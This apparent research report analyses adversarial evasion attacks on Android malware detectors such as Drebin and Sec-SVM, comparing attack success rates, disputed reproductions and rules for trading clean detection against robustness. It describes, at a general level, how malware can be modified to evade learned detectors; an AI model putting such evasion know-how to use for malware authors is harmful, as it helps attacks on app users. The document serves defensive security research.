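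The next test covered attackers who did not know the detector's weights but could query it up to 40 times. It used the paper's own attack, which could make up to 300 modifications, and AdvDroidZero, an earlier attack from 2023. Both detectors used all their features, and each percentage comes from 100 malicious apps.

| Attack and data | Evaded Drebin | Evaded Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| New attack, APG apps | 94% | 96% |
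| New attack, competition apps | 96% | 95% |
| AdvDroidZero, APG apps | 84% | 89% |
| AdvDroidZero, competition apps | 31% | 33% |

At these sample sizes, the standard error of each difference is about 3 to 7 percentage points, so none of the gaps is meaningful. Sec-SVM gave no measurable protection against either attack. This is consistent with the competition, where Sec-SVM's lead over Drebin fell from 181 apps at 25 changes to 68 at 100 changes. This attacker can easily make the extra changes that the caps require.

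The success rates count all apps that evaded the detector, whether or not they still worked. Adjusting for the share of apps that kept their behaviour reduces the new attack's success to between 86% and 88%. AdvDroidZero's success falls further, to about half on the APG apps and less than a fifth on the competition apps, because only 28 of the 50 apps in its test kept their behaviour. The adjustment hardly changes the comparison between Drebin and Sec-SVM, since it uses the same rate for both.

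On the competition's apps, APIGraph, which adds information about what Android's system calls mean, was harder to evade than either SVM, though the new attack still evaded it 85% of the time. Its clean detection rate was 77.2%, about the same as Drebin's. Better features may therefore help more against large attacks than a different distribution of weights, and they need not reduce clean detection.

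### Modified apps that failed to run

Pierazzi and colleagues found a much larger loss of detection on unattacked apps than the competition did. They used 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018 and split them at random so that ageing would not affect their measurement of the attack. Of 5,952 malicious test apps, the plain SVM caught 5,330 (89.5%) and Sec-SVM caught 4,108 (69.0%).

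The cap was chosen to limit Sec-SVM's loss of AUC to 2%. Detection could still fall by 20.5 points because the AUC averages over all false positive rates, including many that no developer would accept. A developer who tunes a cap this way can lose far more detections than the 2% limit suggests.

However, the loss of 20.5 points is a poor estimate of how much caps reduce performance. The counts use each detector's default threshold of zero rather than a shared false positive rate, so Sec-SVM may just have been stricter about flagging apps as malware. Pierazzi and colleagues also had trouble getting their version of Sec-SVM to converge. Scano and colleagues found a loss less than half as large with the same number of features, and the competition's version, which used all features, lost only about two points.

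Every modified app that the attack program managed to build evaded its target, whether the plain SVM or Sec-SVM. The program failed to build 10.5% of the apps aimed at the plain SVM and 19.6% of those aimed at Sec-SVM. If these failures count as detections, the plain SVM caught about 9% of all malicious test apps and Sec-SVM about 14%. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the failures to bugs in a research tool, which a determined attacker could presumably fix.

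They concluded that counting changed features overstates Sec-SVM's protection. Evading it took more feature changes, but the resulting apps differed little in size and complexity from those that evaded the plain SVM. When Scano and colleagues reran a repaired version of this attack, it changed 20.7 features on average to evade Drebin and 26.6 to evade Sec-SVM. The increase was only about 30% because the attack adds many unintended features with each intended one. Scano and colleagues' own, more precise attack changed six times as many features to evade Sec-SVM as to evade Drebin, but still far fewer than the older attack did.

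Scano and colleagues also dispute that the older attack produced working malware. Pierazzi and colleagues had checked that their modified apps could be installed and started on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. With the original code, Scano and colleagues could build only 4 of 100 apps against Drebin and none against Sec-SVM. After one repair they could build and install all 100, but none of the 50 they tried to run worked. After a further repair all 50 ran, and 32 passed a comparison with the original app's recorded behaviour. (The text of the paper says 38, but its table says 32.)

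The retest used a phone with Android 11, which came out after the original experiments, and the result also depended on the versions of several software tools. The failures do not prove that the original apps were broken on the systems of the time, but they show that installing and starting an app is too weak a test of whether its malicious functions survive. Even if the original apps were broken, that would not show that Sec-SVM is secure, because 46 of the 50 apps tested from the newer attack passed the stricter comparison.

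## Choosing how much clean detection to give up

In the 2025 competition, Sec-SVM caught 24 fewer unmodified malicious apps than Drebin but 181 more of those modified with up to 25 feature changes. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often malware authors modify their apps and how much harm each kind of error does. Researchers often make this trade-off earlier, when they pick a rule for tuning the detector.

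### The rule that chose Sec-SVM's caps

In 2017, Demontis and colleagues chose the caps that maximised

A + λS

A is the clean detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%. S is the detection rate under attack, averaged over attack budgets from 1 to M changes, against an attacker who knows the weights. The constant λ sets how many points of clean detection one point of average robustness is worth. It was set to 0.01 to keep the caps from worsening clean performance more than necessary.

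With this λ, one point of clean detection counts as much as 100 points of average robustness. A cap that raises S from 20% to 60% is therefore worth choosing only if it lowers A by less than 0.4 points. Since S cannot rise by more than 100 points, no gain in robustness can justify a clean loss of more than one point. The rule mostly just selects the more robust of caps with almost the same clean detection, which helps to explain why Sec-SVM's clean loss in 2017 was slight.

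However, the rule did not limit the loss relative to the plain SVM, because the plain SVM was not among the candidates. The loosest weight caps that Demontis and colleagues tried were 1 and −1, while the plain SVM's largest absolute weight was about 2.5. If the plain SVM had been a candidate, the rule might have chosen it. On the competition's results it would have, because Sec-SVM's clean loss there was 1.9 points.

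λ also has a more concrete meaning. If a share q of malicious apps is modified, the overall detection rate is (1 − q)A + qS. Dividing by 1 − q gives A + λS with

λ = q / (1 − q)

A λ of 0.01 therefore suits a developer who expects about one malicious app in 101 to be modified and all budgets up to M to be equally likely. A λ of 0.11 suits one who expects one in ten to be modified.

### Multiplied detection rates and hard floors

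Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues used a very different objective to tune the adversarial training of DeepTrust's neural networks:

J = max(0, (TNR − 0.95) / 0.05) · (D₀ · D₂₅ · D₅₀ · D₁₀₀)^(1/4)

TNR is the share of benign apps that the detector classifies as benign, and D₂₅ is the detection rate after up to 25 changes. The first factor is 1 for a detector with no false alarms, 0.8 at a false positive rate of 1%, and 0 at 5% or more. The second factor is the geometric mean of the four detection rates. On the competition's results, J is 0.31 for DeepTrust, 0.15 for Sec-SVM and 0 for Drebin, which detected no malware after 100 changes.

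Because J multiplies the rates, a proportional loss in one can be offset by a proportional gain in another. If Sec-SVM lost one point of its 75.4% clean detection, raising its detection after 100 changes from 5.44% to 5.51% would keep J the same. Doubling that rate to 11% would offset losing half its clean detection. Few users would accept that exchange, but J suits the competition, which ranked detectors by their detection after 100 changes and used clean detection only as the third tie-breaker.

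Setting a limit on the loss of clean detection avoids such results. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) does this for a method that selects features instead of capping weights. The method also maximises a clean score plus λ times a security score, but it measures security as the average number of changes an attacker needs. The researchers chose the highest λ that lowered clean detection by at most one point at 1% false positives. For spam, they tried 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and chose 0.5. These values are not comparable with Sec-SVM's λ because the security scores have different units. If λ is too high, the method selects features that generalise poorly, which lowers detection under attack as well.

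On test emails, clean detection did not differ significantly from that of ordinary feature selection, while detection under attack was always significantly higher. The paper also found that, across 200 linear classifiers, the correlation between the evenness of the weights and the number of changes needed for evasion was almost zero. This is a reason to simulate attacks during tuning instead of using the rule AUC + αE + βS, which relies on evenness.

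| Rule | Largest clean loss it can accept | Choice between Drebin and Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| A + 0.01S | 1 point | Drebin |
| J | No fixed limit | Sec-SVM |
| Floor of 1 point | 1 point | Drebin |
| Floor of 2 points | 2 points | Sec-SVM |

The last two rows show how much the choice of floor can matter. They also show that a floor needs a lot of data, because one percentage point is only 12.5 of the competition's 1,250 malicious apps. If two detectors disagreed on 10% of malicious apps, measuring the gap between them with a standard error of a quarter of a point would take about 16,000 malicious apps. A developer may also give up all the detection the floor allows, even when the last half-point brings almost no robustness.

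### The break-even share of modified malware

A developer can instead ask how much malware would have to be modified for Sec-SVM to catch more overall. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, derive the general answer. If hardening loses a points of clean accuracy and gains g points under attack, it pays once the share of attacked samples exceeds

a / (a + g)

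They put this threshold at about 17% and 10% for two published defences of image classifiers. In malware detection the attacker alters only malicious samples, so the relevant share is the share of malware, not of all apps.

For attacks of up to 25 changes, Sec-SVM's break-even share is 24 / (24 + 181), or about 12%. Suppose a detector scans 10,000 malicious apps. If 500 of them are modified, Sec-SVM misses about 182 more unmodified apps than Drebin and catches only 72 more modified ones. If 2,000 are modified, it misses 154 more unmodified apps and catches 290 more modified ones.

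This calculation treats all misses as equally costly and ignores false alarms. To relax both assumptions, let a missed modified app cost v times as much as a missed unmodified one, and let a false alarm cost r times as much. Sec-SVM's false positive rate was higher than Drebin's by h = 0.08 percentage points. If a share π of all apps is malicious, the break-even share becomes

q = (a + r·h·(1 − π)/π) / (a + v·g)

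| Costs | 25 changes | 50 changes | Modified files | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All misses equal, false alarms ignored | 12% | 15% | 20% | 26% |
| Missing modified malware costs five times as much | 3% | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| Missing modified malware costs half as much | 21% | 27% | 33% | 41% |
| A false alarm costs as much as a miss, 10% of apps malicious | 16% | 21% | 27% | 36% |
| A false alarm costs as much as a miss, 1% of apps malicious | 60% | 79% | Never | Never |

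The "Modified files" column comes from the competition's problem-space track.

A bank worried about a skilled attacker who targets its customers might reasonably use the second row. An app store that mostly faces crude, mass-produced malware might be closer to the first or third row. If modified malware does more damage because it stays undetected for longer, v should include the extra damage.

The last two rows depend on a difference of only four false alarms, which could easily be chance. They also depend on how common malware is. *TESSERACT* (2024) collects estimates of malware's share of Android apps, from about 6% in one company's data to 16.3% in AndroZoo. If false alarms and misses are weighted equally, the break-even share at 25 changes would be 19% at the lower estimate and 14% at the higher.

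The clean loss is also uncertain. The gap is 24 apps, with an unpaired standard error of 21 apps. Moving the gap by one standard error in either direction gives a break-even share at 25 changes of between 2% and 20%. The middle of this range is more likely than the ends because the loss on the APG apps was similar, at 2.2 points.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) models an attacker who chooses how often to attack and a defender who chooses when to raise an alarm. In equilibrium, the more harm a false alarm does to the defender, the higher the attacker's payoff and the lower the defender's. A developer can therefore improve security without changing the detector's weights by making false alarms less harmful, for example by sending flagged apps to a second check instead of blocking them.

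### Estimating the share and anticipating the attacker

Nobody has a good figure for how much real malware is modified to evade a learned detector. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics and that, as a result, security practitioners have not prioritised defences against adversarial machine learning. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly reports no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients against network intrusion detection.

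This is a good reason to doubt that 12% of malware has been optimised against a detector's weights. Evasion could still be common, since an attacker can add benign code or encrypt strings without computing anything. For such crude changes, the problem-space figure of 20% is a better guide than the feature-space figures, though the competition's attack was only one example of a crude change.

A detector's own alarms are a poor guide to how much malware has been modified to evade it, because they exclude successful evasions. Suppose 12% of malware were modified with up to 25 changes. Drebin catches 77% of unmodified malware and 0.5% of modified malware, so only about one in 1,200 of its correct alarms would be a modified app. A developer who counted modified apps among the alarms would conclude that evasion is very rare. A random sample of the apps that the detector passed is much more informative,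 provided analysts can run those apps or wait for antivirus companies to label them.

The share also depends on what attackers stand to gain. In the model of Samsinger and colleagues, a rational attacker alters every sample within reach if the expected reward exceeds the cost. They think attacks cost so little that this will usually be true, which makes the share of samples an attacker can alter the most important number in the decision.

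Their attacker earns nothing without an attack, whereas a malware author can always release the unmodified app. About 23% of unmodified malware got past Drebin and 25% got past Sec-SVM. Up to 25 changes raised these rates to 99.5% and 85%, an increase of 77 points against Drebin and 60 against Sec-SVM. Replacing Drebin with Sec-SVM would therefore deter only authors for whom modifying an app costs between 60% and 77% of what they gain by getting it through. Automated tools probably make the cost far lower, so caps are unlikely to reduce the number of attacks.

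Attackers are more likely to respond to the caps by making more changes. If they go from 25 changes to 100, the break-even share rises from 12% to 26%. In the tests by Scano and colleagues, where attackers could make up to 300 changes, Sec-SVM had no measurable advantage over Drebin. In that case, no share of modified malware would make up for its loss in clean detection. The assumed number of changes matters at least as much as the share of modified malware, and a developer should base that number on what attackers could do after learning about the defence.

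### Spending the clean loss where it helps most

Using the same weight cap for all features reduces clean detection somewhat without any benefit in some cases. For example, it limits positive weights on permissions, even though attackers can hardly remove permissions.

Suppose a malicious app scores 3 above the threshold. If no weight is below −0.5, adding six features could bring it down to the threshold. With a lower cap of −0.1, the attacker needs to add at least 30. But removing a system call with a weight of +1, if the attacker can do so, lowers the score as much as adding ten of those features. Upper caps are therefore worth the loss in clean detection mainly on code features that attackers can hide.

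A developer can test the caps one feature group at a time, tightening those on permissions, network addresses or system calls while leaving the others alone. The tightest caps should go to the groups where tightening most improves detection under attack for each clean detection lost. If the developer is unsure how easily attackers can change a group, using the same caps for all features is safer, since an attacker will look for any group wrongly left uncapped.

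### Tracing the frontier

One capped detector and one plain detector give only two points. To see the available choices, a developer can train the same program with a range of caps, including infinite ones, and set every detector to the same false positive rate on later benign apps. Plotting detection under attack against clean detection then shows the frontier, which consists of the detectors that no other detector beats on both measures. These figures are invented:

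| Cap | Clean detection | Detection under attack | Break-even share against the next looser cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 5% | |
| 1 | 89.8% | 20% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 89.0% | 36% | 4.8% |
| 0.25 | 86.0% | 45% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 78.0% | 43% | Never |

A developer who expects 10% of malware to be modified should choose a cap of 0.5, the tightest cap whose break-even share is below 10% when each cap is compared with the next looser one. Tightening the cap from 0.5 to 0.25 loses 3 points of detection on unmodified malware and gains 9 on modified malware, so its break-even share is 25%. Comparing each cap only with the plain SVM can lead to a worse choice, because 0.25 then loses 4 points and gains 40, a break-even share of 9%, even though most of that gain is already available at 0.5. The cap of 0.1 is off the frontier because 0.25 is better on both measures.

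Samsinger and colleagues found a similar pattern for an image defence that reuses each batch of training images m times to build attacks. The undefended model was best when attackers altered up to about 10% of images, m = 2 was best from 10% to 30%, and m = 8 was best above that. The settings m = 4 and m = 10 were never best.

The developer should space the caps more closely where the frontier bends. Drawing the frontier for two or three attack budgets also helps, because the best cap for ten changes may be a poor one for fifty. Choosing among many caps favours those that did well by chance on the validation apps, so the developer should test the final choice on apps not used in the selection.

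### When to change the features or the model

Other detectors can be compared on the same plot. DeepTrust caught more malware than Drebin in the competition, both with and without an attack, but it raised more false alarms. If 10% of apps are malicious, DeepTrust raises about 5.6 more false alarms than Drebin for every 100 malicious apps and catches one more of those apps when none is modified. It is therefore better than Drebin at any share of modified malware if a false alarm is less than about a fifth as harmful as a miss. If the two are equally harmful, DeepTrust becomes better than Drebin once 11% of malware is modified with up to 25 changes, compared with 16% for Sec-SVM.

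Defending against large numbers of added features calls for a monotone detector, one whose score never falls when a feature is added. A linear SVM becomes monotone when every lower cap is zero, but then no feature can count as evidence that an app is benign. Herzog and colleagues cite earlier work in which monotonicity reduced the detection rate by about 13%. If Drebin lost 13 points this way, it would catch about 64% of malware however many features the attacker added. It would then catch more malware overall than ordinary Drebin once more than 17% of malware carried enough additions to defeat the ordinary version. The corresponding threshold for Sec-SVM is 26% at 100 changes. The estimate for monotone Drebin is rough because the 13% comes from a different detector.

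Herzog and colleagues built MalSets to avoid most of this loss. A text encoder turns each feature's name into a list of numbers, and the detector keeps the largest value in each position across all of an app's features. Adding a feature can never lower these values, and the final step never turns a higher value into a lower score, so adding features can't lower an app's score. Benign evidence can still influence what the detector learns about each feature. In a 30-month test on Google Play apps, with regular retraining, MalSets was the only detector on the frontier that none of the attacks evaded. The guarantee covers only additions, so an attacker who removes or encrypts code may still succeed.

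MalSets also reads features that did not exist during training. In the same data, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period never appeared in the training year, and a fixed list of 10,000 features kept a median of only 28% of an app's strings. Changing the caps cannot recover information missing from the detector's input. If every model on the plot fails at about the same budget, better features will probably help more than further tuning. Demontis and colleagues suggest running an app and observing its behaviour if it contains routines that load hidden code at runtime, which would limit this slower analysis to the apps that need it.
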